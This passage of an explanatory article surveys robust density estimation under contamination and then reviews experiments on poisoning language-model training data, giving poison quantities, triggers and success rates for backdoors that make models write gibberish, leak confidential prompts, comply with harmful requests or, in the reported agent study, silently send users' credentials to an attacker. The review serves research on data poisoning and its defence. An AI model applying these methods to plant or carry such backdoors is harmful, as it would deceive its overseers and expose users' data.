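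The estimator is also impractical because no known algorithm computes it in polynomial time. Jung and Gao conjecture that the standard alternative, maximum likelihood, has a far from optimal dependence on ε. Not knowing ε seems to cause less difficulty here than in the impossibility theorem, since the fixed width of the Gaussians determines the smoothness in advance. In an application to estimating many means at once, Jung and Gao note that Lepski's method can reduce the need to know ε.

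A builder could fit such a mixture to document embeddings and check the fit. A poor fit could mean that the corpus contains outliers or that the model is wrong. A good fit would not rule out outliers, because if they follow one more Gaussian of the same width in the same region, the contaminated sample still follows a Gaussian mixture exactly.

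## What the rates say about GANs, diffusion models and language models

Image and text generators don't use wavelet estimates, so the rates matter for them only if they carry over to the way these models learn, which depends largely on the training loss. Some GANs minimize an IPM, and the theory covers an idealized version of them. The results are less complete for diffusion models, which minimize squared error, and language models, which minimize log loss.

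### A GAN as a density estimate

Training a GAN's discriminator amounts to searching for the test function whose average differs most between real and generated images, and that largest difference is an IPM. The generator's parameters then change so as to reduce it. After perfect training, the generator's distribution is

P̂ = argmin over Q of d(Q, P̃),

where d is the IPM, Q ranges over all distributions the generator can produce, and P̃ represents the training data. This formula fits the Wasserstein GAN. The original GAN minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead, for which Singh and colleagues need slightly different assumptions.

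The theory uses a smoothed version of the sample as P̃. If P̃ were the raw sample, a large enough generator could reach a distance of zero by reproducing the training images. Practitioners do something similar when they add noise to the training images, which is called instance noise. Uppal and colleagues describe it as mathematically equivalent to kernel smoothing.

The triangle inequality shows how accurate the result is. Suppose the generator can produce some distribution Q* within δ of the target P. Since P̂ is at least as close to P̃ as Q* is,

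d(P̂, P) ≤ d(P̂, P̃) + d(P̃, P) ≤ d(Q*, P̃) + d(P̃, P) ≤ δ + 2·d(P̃, P).

The distance between a perfectly trained GAN and the target is thus at most about twice the distance between the smoothed estimate P̃ it imitates and the target, plus the error due to the generator's limited size. If P̃ is robust to outliers, the GAN is too.

Singh and colleagues proved that lower bounds for density estimation also apply to GANs, even though a GAN produces images without computing a density. Their argument covers any sampler, meaning a program that turns training data and random numbers into new examples. With enough examples from a good sampler, one can fit a density as close as desired to the sampler's own distribution, so the density's distance from the target is essentially no greater than the sampler's. Any lower bound for density estimation is therefore also a lower bound for sampling, up to a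 constant. Conversely, anyone with a good density estimate can draw samples from it by standard Monte Carlo methods.

The proof allows unlimited computation and assumes that the sampler's distribution belongs to the same smooth class as the target. Singh and colleagues call this assumption the most mysterious of their four, because little is known about optimal samplers for large classes. The argument doesn't depend on where the training data came from, so the contamination terms apply to samplers too.

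### Learning a contaminated Gaussian with a GAN

*Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gave the first guarantee for GANs under Huber contamination, for the much simpler target of estimating the centre of a bell-shaped distribution in p dimensions. The best possible squared error is of order max(p/n, ε²). Tukey's median achieves it, but even approximate algorithms for that median take time exponential in p.

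Gao and colleagues noticed that Tukey's median has the structure of a GAN. It is the centre that minimises the difference between the model and the data, as measured by the best half-space discriminator. Replacing the half-spaces with a small neural network gives an estimator that ordinary gradient training can compute.

The discriminator's architecture strongly affected how well GANs resisted outliers. In one experiment, 80 percent of the data came from a bell curve centred at 1, and the other 20 percent, the outliers, came from a bell curve centred at t. A GAN whose discriminator had no hidden layer estimated the centre at roughly the overall mean, 0.8 + 0.2t, which is 2.8 for t = 10. With one hidden layer, the estimate stayed near 1 however large t was. The error of this second estimate was greatest for moderate t, where the outliers are hard to distinguish from ordinary data.

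A discriminator without a hidden layer cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean, so the generator only has to match the sample mean. A hidden layer with bounded outputs limits how much a distant observation can contribute. Gao and colleagues proved that a GAN with such a layer achieves the optimal rate, and *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models* (2021) describes later GAN estimators that also do so for the covariance matrix.

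This robustness also depends on the generator being unable to reproduce a second cluster, because it can only shift a single bell curve. Generators flexible enough for photographs do not have this limitation.

### Corollary 6 and its conditions

Uppal and colleagues extended the guarantee to flexible generators in 2020. Their Corollary 6 applies to arbitrary contamination, with target densities of smoothness σ_g > D/p_g and test functions of smoothness σ_d > D/p_d. For any δ > 0 there is a GAN estimate P̂ whose worst-case expected error is at most

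δ + R(n) + ε,

up to constants and logarithmic factors. R(n) is again the minimax risk on clean data, and δ is the error due to the limited size of the networks.

The condition on the test functions removes the spike term. It holds for Wasserstein loss in every dimension but not for the sup-norm, L² loss or even total variation, whose test functions may have jumps.

The corollary also prescribes the size of the networks, whose depth grows at most logarithmically in n or 1/δ and whose other dimensions grow polynomially. The exponent of that polynomial can be large. In a similar 2018 theorem by Singh and colleagues, the generator has about δ^(−D/t) parameters, where t is the smoothness of the density. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an approximation error of one half requires 2¹⁰⁰ parameters, or about 10³⁰, when D = 100 and t = 1. With the same D and t = 50, an error of 0.01 requires only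 about 10,000 parameters.

Perfect optimization is a stronger assumption. Real training alternates small gradient steps for the two networks and can settle on a poor solution. Gao and colleagues show this even in one dimension, for a GAN based on total variation whose exact solution is a statistically optimal estimator. When 20 percent of the data came from a distant cluster, gradient steps could move the estimated centre steadily away from the truth, despite a good starting point, because the discriminator was stuck at the wrong local maximum.

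The GAN in the corollary is trained to match a wavelet thresholding estimate rather than the raw data. Under Wasserstein loss, a linear wavelet estimate is also optimal, so instance noise, a form of linear smoothing, is closer to the theory than it looks, although the corollary does not cover it. If the contamination is bounded, a version of the GAN based on the adaptive wavelet estimate works even when the exact smoothness of the target is unknown.

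Corollary 6 does not guarantee that the GAN will leave out the outliers. In any IPM, the distance from the contaminated mixture to P is exactly ε times the distance from G to P. With ε = 0.01, a GAN that learned the mixture perfectly would satisfy the bound while producing one outlier in every hundred images.

### One percent in 100 dimensions

Under Wasserstein loss, one percent contamination adds an error of about 0.01 whatever the dimension, while the error without contamination depends heavily on the dimension. The table assumes a density of smoothness 1 and leaves out constants, which may depend on D.

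| Dimension | Clean error with a billion observations | Observations needed for a clean error of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.001 | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.03 | 10¹² |
| 100 | 0.67 | 10¹⁰² |

At D = 100, contamination raises the total error from 0.67 to 0.68. The increase looks negligible only because the clean error is so large that the model would be useless even without outliers. At D = 4, the same increase of 0.01 is ten times the clean error.

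Image generators work well with far fewer than 10¹⁰² images, so real images cannot be like the worst case. Singh and colleagues suggest that images probably have smooth densities and lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If so, the effective clean error is far smaller than the last row implies, and contamination matters more. The error from contamination also does not shrink with more data, which is why *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, calls Huber's model quite pessimistic.

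### Diffusion models and squared error

To train a diffusion model, developers add a random amount of noise to each image and have a network predict the noise from the result. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and the actual noise. Learning to predict the noise is equivalent to learning the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy images. The score gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. To generate an image, the trained model starts from pure noise and follows these directions.

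Squared error gives outliers a strong influence. If r is the prediction error, the loss is r² and its gradient is proportional to r, so an example with ten times the error pulls ten times as hard on the network's parameters. If 99 observations equal 0 and one equals 100, the single number that minimizes squared error is the mean, 1, while the median, 0, minimizes absolute error.

Huber's 1964 remedy was a loss that is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

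- r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ;
- δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| > δ.

Its gradient never exceeds δ, so no single example can pull harder than that. (This δ is a threshold, unrelated to the approximation error of a GAN.)

Khrapov, Popov and colleagues (*Improving Diffusion Models's Data-Corruption Resistance using Scheduled Pseudo-Huber Loss*, 2024) trained diffusion models with a smooth version of the Huber loss. They varied its threshold with the noise level, to give more protection against corrupted data in the early steps of generation and finer detail in the last ones. They then fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion on seven small sets of pictures, replacing up to 45 percent of each set with off-topic images. At 45 percent, the scheduled loss kept the output closer to what clean training produces in five of the seven cases. For a set of landscapes, the drop in similarity to the clean pictures shrank from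 0.38 to 0.06, but in another case it grew from zero to 0.22.

Moradi and Paynabar (2025), in *RDDPM*, treat noise prediction as an ordinary regression problem, which lets them use robust regression methods. Besides Huber's loss, they tried trimming, which discards the examples with the largest errors in each batch. They applied these methods to industrial inspection, where a model should learn what undamaged products look like even though about 19 percent of its training images show defects. Their best results were about 8 percent better than those of earlier diffusion methods on a standard measure of how well a method locates defects.

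*Robust Diffusion Models via Divergence-Induced Weighted Denoising* (Li and Dong, 2026) derives the loss from a choice of divergence between the true and the learned denoising steps. Let m be the squared prediction error multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise level. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives every example a weight of 1, as in standard training. The Hellinger distance gives a weight of e^(−m/4), which is about 0.78 for m = 1 and 0.007 for m = 20. A very large error therefore has almost no influence on training, whereas under Huber's loss it would have the maximum influence. The negative exponential divergence reduces the weight of large errors slightly faster than the Hellinger distance does.

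Li and Dong tested these losses on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They replaced a share ε of the training images with damaged ones, in equal parts images with a patch of noise, blurred images, images with scattered black and white pixels, and images with altered contrast. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To compute it, one passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and summarizes each set of outputs by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The FID is

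‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) ),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three training runs.

| Contamination | Squared error | Hellinger | Negative exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.4 ± 12.3 | 31.8 ± 1.7 | 32.4 ± 2.4 |
| 10% | 48.8 ± 11.0 | 40.5 ± 5.7 | 39.8 ± 3.8 |
| 20% | 67.7 ± 32.6 | 66.5 ± 27.9 | 62.2 ± 18.3 |
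| 30% | 93.0 ± 29.6 | 91.9 ± 33.4 | 77.5 ± 19.7 |

At 30 percent, the negative exponential loss lowered the average FID from 93.0 to 77.5. With three runs each and standard deviations this large, the standard error of the difference is about 20, assuming the runs are independent, so the improvement of 15.5 could easily be due to chance. The Hellinger loss hardly improved on squared error. In a comparison based on a single run, both new losses scored about 55, against 94 for Huber's loss and 90.5 for clipped squared error, but Li and Dong had not tuned the thresholds of the latter two.

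All of these losses reduce an outlier's influence only while the network is bad at predicting the noise added to it, and more careful experiments would not remove this limitation. When there is little noise, an image close to a cluster of outliers almost certainly came from that cluster, so a sufficiently flexible network trained for long enough will learn to denoise it into an outlier whichever of these losses is used. A poisoner could also choose sharp, ordinary pictures with misleading content, which would probably produce small errors and keep nearly their full weight, while a rare but genuine image may lose weight. Robust losses also sacrifice some accuracy in principle because, as Khrapov and colleagues point out, predicting the noise is equivalent to learning the score only under squared error.

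### Guarantees for learning the score

Schwank, McCormack and Drton (2025), in *Robust Score Matching*, prove a guarantee against an intelligent attacker who may alter a share of the observations arbitrarily. They consider exponential families, whose log density is a weighted sum of known functions plus a constant. For these models the score-matching loss is a quadratic function of the weights θ,

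½ θᵀΓθ − gᵀθ,

in which the data appear only through two averages, Γ and g. Schwank and colleagues divide the data into blocks, average each block, and replace the overall average with the geometric median of the block averages, the point with the smallest total distance to them. As long as the altered observations spoil a small enough share of the blocks, the median stays near the clean average. The estimate converges to the truth if the number of altered observations grows more slowly than n. A neural network's loss does not reduce to two averages, so the method does not transfer directly to image generators.

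A more general result comes from Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*. They suppose that the training distribution and the target are a Wasserstein distance w apart, in the version that averages squared distances. The noise level runs from t₀, where an image is nearly finished, to T, where it is almost pure noise. In a fixed dimension D, their estimator's mean squared error in the score is at most of order

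1 / ( n(T−t₀)·t₀^(D/2) ) + w² / ( t₀(T−t₀) ).

Both terms match lower bounds, and the estimator does not need w as an input. The same two-part form holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generated images, measured at noise level t₀.

Luo and colleagues do not treat Huber contamination, but their upper bound implies a bound for it. If no two images are more than a distance of 1 apart, turning a share ε of clean images into outliers gives w² ≤ ε. With t₀ = 0.01 and T = 1, one percent contamination then adds an error of at most about 1. Luo and colleagues prove that D can be replaced by 4 if the images lie in a four-dimensional subspace, and the first term for a billion images is then only about 0.00001. In 100 dimensions without such structure, the first term is 10⁹¹. As with GANs, the contamination error is small compared with the first term only where the theory guarantees nothing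 even for clean data.

### Why language models fall outside the theorems

A language model's training loss is the average of −log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the model assigns to a training text x. With unlimited data, minimizing this loss is the same as minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model, which is not an IPM. The difference matters most for texts to which the model assigns low probability, because −log q(x) grows without limit as q(x) approaches zero, while a bounded test function limits how much any text can contribute to an IPM.

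Suppose one percent of the training documents are outliers, each 1,000 tokens long. A model that has learned their style might have a loss of 2 nats per token on them (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), and a model that has not might have a loss of 3. Ignoring the outliers then raises the average loss by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 nats per training document, but it adds at most 0.01 to the total variation distance. Training on log loss therefore pushes the model strongly towards learning the outliers.

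Learning them need not do much damage to the average loss on clean text. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would give every clean document at least (1−ε) times its true probability. Its loss on that document would exceed the ideal by at most

−log(1−ε),

which is about 0.01 nats for ε = 0.01. Over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.00001 nats per token. The bound holds for every outlier distribution, including a malicious one, so a planted backdoor need not show up in the average loss.

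In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured the loss directly by training GPT-2-sized models (124 million parameters) on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens. Five percent noise raised the loss on clean text by 0.2 percent, and 20 percent noise by about 1 percent. Their theoretical explanation uses Huber's model and assumes that noise and clean text never overlap.

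The measured increase in loss is small, but much larger than a perfectly learned mixture would require. At 20 percent noise in sequences of 1,024 tokens, learning the mixture perfectly would raise the loss by at most 0.0002 nats per token, less than a hundredth of a percent of a typical loss of about 3 nats. Most of the increase must therefore come from imperfect learning. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the one with 20 percent noise saw a fifth less clean text. The gap narrowed when Ru and colleagues compared models that had seen equal amounts of clean text.

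Random tokens also differ from poison because they contain almost nothing to learn. When Ru and colleagues drew the noise from a narrow range of tokens, which is easier to learn, the model's loss on clean text was lower than with uniform noise. Yet average loss evidently doesn't capture everything noise does to a model, since a linear classifier using this model's internal features averaged 69.8 percent on four text-classification tasks, compared with 71.2 percent for the model trained on clean text. The difference disappeared when the classifier was a small neural network.

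*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) fits the test loss of language models with the formula

L = E + B / (N^β · Q^γ),

where N is the number of training tokens, Q is a measure of data quality, and the other letters are fitted constants. Lower quality acts here like a smaller dataset, and enough extra data makes up for it. That seems to contradict the permanent error in Huber's model. But a permanent error of 0.00001 nats per token would be invisible in such a fit, so the formula cannot show whether one exists. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) also counts the cost of noise in data, as the number of training tokens that a more robust model saves in reaching the same loss on clean text.

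The Besov rates are also hard to apply to text because they depend on smoothness, and text is discrete, so its probability has no natural way to vary smoothly from one token to another. The results for a finite list of values don't require smoothness, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ sequences of 1,024 tokens, and nearly every long text in a corpus is unique. The sample average, which is optimal for such lists under several losses, gives probability zero to any text outside the sample, so its log loss on that text is infinite. A language model has to generalize from one context to another, and none of the contamination rates describes how well it can do so.

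*Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025) accounts for the sequential structure of text by modelling errors one token at a time. Each correct token turns into another with a certain probability, while the tokens before it stay intact. A model trained without correction learns the corrupted probabilities. For example, if the next word is "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" otherwise, and 5 percent of the answers are flipped, the model learns 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. Someone who knows the error rates can build them into the loss and recover 0.9. In practice the rates are unknown, and estimating them requires clean data. Poisoned documents also violate the assumption that the earlier tokens are intact, because whoever writes the false answer can also write the question before it.

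## Experiments on whether the fraction or the number of poisoned documents matters

In Huber's model, the error from contamination depends on the fraction ε of the data that is contaminated. If poisoning a language model worked the same way, an attacker would need more poisoned documents for a larger corpus, whereas a larger corpus would give no protection if a fixed number were enough. Several groups have tested which is the case by training models on data they poisoned themselves.

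### A budget of 0.1 percent

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, so each training set contained 100 million poisoned tokens. They then post-trained each model on clean data to turn it into a chatbot, first with example conversations and then with pairs of better and worse answers.

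The experiments tested four behaviours, each in its own set of models. Three were still measurable after post-training: writing gibberish when a trigger appears, repeating a confidential prompt when a trigger appears, and favouring a particular product or false claim without a trigger. Some models wrote gibberish in response to every triggered prompt. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, failed because the models had not learned it reliably before post-training.

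For the gibberish backdoor, Zhang and colleagues then reduced the budget in steps to 0.0001 percent. The backdoor still persisted through post-training at 0.001 percent, or one million tokens.

These experiments could not separate the effect of the fraction of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. Every corpus had 100 billion tokens, so reducing the fraction reduced the number in proportion. The distinction matters in practice because an attack that needs 0.1 percent of a trillion-token corpus needs a billion tokens, far more text than most attackers could place.

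### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the corpus. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, so the corpora ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They ran each of the 24 combinations with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

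The planted behaviour was again to produce gibberish after a trigger, which researchers can measure without post-training. Souly and colleagues measured it with perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. They had each model continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text is then noticeably garbled.

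The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every model size with 250. The last column of the table gives approximate values for 250 documents, taken from training curves published by Anthropic, one of the organizations that ran the study.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poison as a share of tokens | Increase in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
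| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the corpus fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect did not shrink. With 250 documents, the smallest model acquired the backdoor last and had the weakest version of it. With 500 documents, all four model sizes ended between about 355 and 460.

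The timing of the effect also suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than the fraction. With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, the perplexity of triggered text in the largest model began to rise after 55 to 60 percent of training, and with 500 it began to rise after 20 to 25 percent. In both cases, the model had by then been trained on roughly 100 to 150 poisoned documents.

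In the main comparison, the larger models also had more clean data. Souly and colleagues cite evidence that larger models are easier to poison, which could hide any weakening of the attack by the extra clean data. The runs with half and twice the usual data address this by keeping the model the same. In the 600-million-parameter model, the climb began after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whatever the amount of clean data, so dilution had little effect over a fourfold range. The main runs cover a 22-fold range, but model size grew along with the amount of clean data.

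### Rate, density and order

Souly and colleagues ran tests that took less compute by resuming training from intermediate versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. The behaviour they planted was the switch from English to German.

The experiments continued training for 300 batches of 1,024 text sequences each and varied the share of poisoned sequences from 0.1 to 5 percent, or about 300 to 15,000 sequences. The attack success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned sequences the model had been trained on, not on how thinly they were spread through the data.

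The density of poisoned sequences within a batch made some difference. Souly and colleagues tested poisoned batches in which 10, 25 or 50 percent of the sequences were poisoned, and higher densities required more poisoned sequences to reach the same success rate. Training adjusts the model once per batch, so putting the same number of poisoned sequences into fewer batches means fewer adjustments based on poisoned data. They suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, but have not tested this. They expect a realistic attack to put only a few poisoned documents in any batch, in which case density would hardly matter.

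To test the effect of timing, they inserted batches consisting entirely of poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 training batches. By then the model had trained on about 73, 149 or 298 billion clean tokens. With the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held at the same low value, four poisoned batches produced a high success rate at all three points. With Pythia's original learning rates, a similar number of batches was enough, but the results at the earliest point were noisier.

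Four full batches contain about 4,100 sequences, many more than the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the behaviour was different and the poison came in only four training steps, but 250 is not a general threshold even within this study.

### Fading under clean training

A backdoor can weaken if training continues on clean data. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia until nearly every trigger caused a switch to German, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more batches. The success rate fell slowly, and how quickly depended on how they had mixed in the poison. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 batches. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about the cause.

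In a separate run, they poisoned the model with five full batches near the end of its training. The success rate then fell by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in clean training. The model had also begun to switch language after strings that only resembled the trigger, but clean training soon removed this error. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model scored within about one percentage point of the original.

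In the 72 main runs, poisoned documents appeared at random points until the end of training, so the backdoor had little time to fade. An attacker whose documents appear only early in training could need more of them.

Souly and colleagues report that the backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive post-training, although they used relatively small models and only supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). They consider it an open question whether backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Their figure of 250 documents therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, not to finished assistants.

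### Fine-tuning on poisoned examples

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. They aimed to make the model comply with harmful requests only when the requests contained a trigger. They increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and found that the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They obtained the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Both results apply to poisoned examples shuffled at random among the others.

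Varying the amount of data a hundredfold for a single model gives better evidence against dilution than the pretraining runs do, but it tests only one kind of dilution. For every poisoned example, the data also contained one harmful question without the trigger, followed by a refusal, so poison made up half of the examples with harmful questions in every run. The added examples were ordinary instructions, which have little bearing on how the model should answer a harmful question. The experiment does not show what would happen if the number of refusals grew a hundredfold.

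In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about agents, models that act by running commands on a computer. Their attacker publishes a fine-tuned model and controls all of its fine-tuning data, unlike someone who posts text on the web. Once the system date reaches a chosen year, the agent sends the user's credentials to the attacker while carrying out the requested task, without mentioning it.

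Each of 161 experiments fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if it worked on at least 90 percent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it, even when almost half of the data was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number matters and the share does not. Their evidence for the second part is weaker than they suggest.

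| Poisoned share of examples | Runs with an installed backdoor |
|---|---|
| Below 15% | 0 of 18 |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 |
| 25–35% | 22 of 48 |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 |
| Above 65% | 4 of 4 |

The claim that success does not rise steadily with the share is based on a single drop, from 22 of 48 runs to 6 of 17, which could easily be chance. The effects of share and number are also hard to separate in this design, because the clean data varied only fourfold. With at most 3,181 clean examples, a share below 15 percent always means fewer than about 560 poisoned examples. The failures at high shares with fewer than 750 poisoned examples are better evidence, since they show that a large share is not enough when the number is small.

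The threshold is also not sharp. In four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples that differed only in the random seed, the backdoor worked on 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent of triggered requests. The final training losses were within 0.007 of each other, so the loss did not indicate which runs had succeeded.

The share of poisoned examples affected whether an installed backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. An attacker in this position therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor and enough clean ones to keep the model from misbehaving without the trigger.

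### Agents poisoned during pretraining

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted an agent backdoor through the pretraining data alone. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent by training it on clean data in three stages: example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on computer tasks that a program could check. The backdoor was designed to make the finished agent run a program chosen by the attacker whenever it encountered the trigger.

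The experiments tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to get the agent to read, for example by placing it on a web page. The other was ordinary text that can occur in a user's own request. The experiments sampled 32 responses per prompt. The main measure counts a prompt as a success if at least one response contains the attacker's command. The table gives this measure and the percentage of individual responses that contain the command, both after all three stages and averaged over three training runs.

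| Trigger | Measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | At least one of 32 | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text | Single response | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | At least one of 32 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Single response | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned ones almost never produced it without the trigger. Models of all three sizes were trained on the same amount of poison in a corpus of the same size, so neither the number nor the fraction can explain why the backdoor was stronger in larger models. Individual runs varied widely, and with the ordinary trigger the three models with 1.7 billion parameters scored from 24 to 84 percent on the main measure.

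Hu and colleagues then reduced the poison in the largest model, using the rare string and one run per setting. At 0.0005 percent of 100 billion tokens, the poison was 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, slightly more than the 420,000 tokens Souly and colleagues used to plant their gibberish backdoor. When the finished agent responded to each prompt 32 times, it produced the attacker's command at least once for 1.4 percent of prompts. It produced the command in 0.07 percent of single responses.

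A similar amount of poisoned text thus had a large effect in one study and a barely measurable one in the other, so half a million poisoned tokens do not guarantee a strong backdoor. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference, because Hu and colleagues planted a more specific behaviour and measured it after extensive post-training.

Further single runs used a corpus suited to each model's size. The table shows the results for the rare string, again as the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 responses. A dash marks a combination with no reported run.

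| Parameters and corpus | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, 15 billion tokens | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, 40 billion tokens | 0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With the ordinary trigger, 250 documents also had no effect at any of the three sizes. These documents were about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much text as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. The lack of effect is therefore not a failed replication of their result.

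Neither the number nor the fraction of poisoned documents explains the results in the last column. The same 50,000 documents had by far the largest effect in the middle model, although their share of the corpus was largest for the smallest model. The middle model's 20.8 percent is also higher than the 4.0 percent average for models of this size trained with ten times as many poisoned documents and four times the share. The most likely reason is chance variation between runs, which is too large for single runs to show whether the number or the fraction matters.

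### Brand preferences

Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to make models prefer one company over a competitor, a behaviour that needs no trigger. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, with 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 percent of the tokens poisoned. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen company than to the same answer with the names swapped, and averaged the results over three pairs of companies. Before post-training, models trained without poison scored 52 to 55 percent.

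Graf and colleagues report their results by poison rate, which can be converted to a number of tokens. At a fixed rate of 0.001 percent, the effect grew from 3 percentage points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest, while the poison grew from about 26,000 to 520,000 tokens. Two of their models allow a closer comparison, because one has about eleven times as many parameters and training tokens as the other. The table shows the increase in the score before post-training, with the poison rate in brackets.

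| Poisoned tokens, approximately | 65 million parameters | 709 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | +3.0 points (0.001%) | – |
| 270,000 | +9.5 points (0.01%) | +11.1 points (0.001%) |
| 2.7 million | +18.6 points (0.1%) | +17.6 points (0.01%) |
| 28 million | – | +20.7 points (0.1%) |

Similar amounts of poison produced similar effects, even though the poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten. The other sizes fit the same pattern fairly well, and the effect levels off at around 20 points. This supports the finding of Souly and colleagues for a very different behaviour, which shifts gradually instead of appearing at a threshold. But as in their main runs, the model grows along with the corpus, so the larger model size could again be offsetting the dilution of the poison.

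Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, especially in the larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the effect fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with backdoors stronger in larger models after post-training. One possible reason is that clean post-training data contain ordinary questions but no triggers, so they do little to correct how a model responds to triggers. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that product preferences survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They saw no clear effect of model size, except that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that makes them repeat confidential prompts. The studies used different post-training data and amounts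 of poison, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

### Larger models and other behaviours

The number of documents needed depends heavily on the behaviour. Gibberish took between 100 and 250 documents, while 2,500 documents had almost no effect on Hu and colleagues' finished agents. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, even 100 million tokens did not teach models to comply with harmful requests. The number is "near-constant" only in the sense that, for a given behaviour, it changes little as the corpus grows.

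The number of poisoned documents is also hard to interpret without knowing their length. Half a million tokens is about 300 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, 2,500 of the length Hu and colleagues used, or roughly 10,000 of the short passages Graf and colleagues used. None of the three 2026 studies repeated the gibberish experiment, so the evidence for a threshold between 100 and 250 documents still comes from the original 72 runs.

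Those runs also include the largest model in any of these pretraining experiments, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens. Frontier models are much larger. Even in the final mix of Olmo 3, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one in every 13 million web documents. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Developers often add a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a larger share of high-quality data. Hu and colleagues note that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown.

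Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, using several poison rates. Developers could then test the finished models to measure how much poisoned text a backdoor needs at that scale and whether it survives the whole training process.

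## Why a small average error does not protect rare inputs

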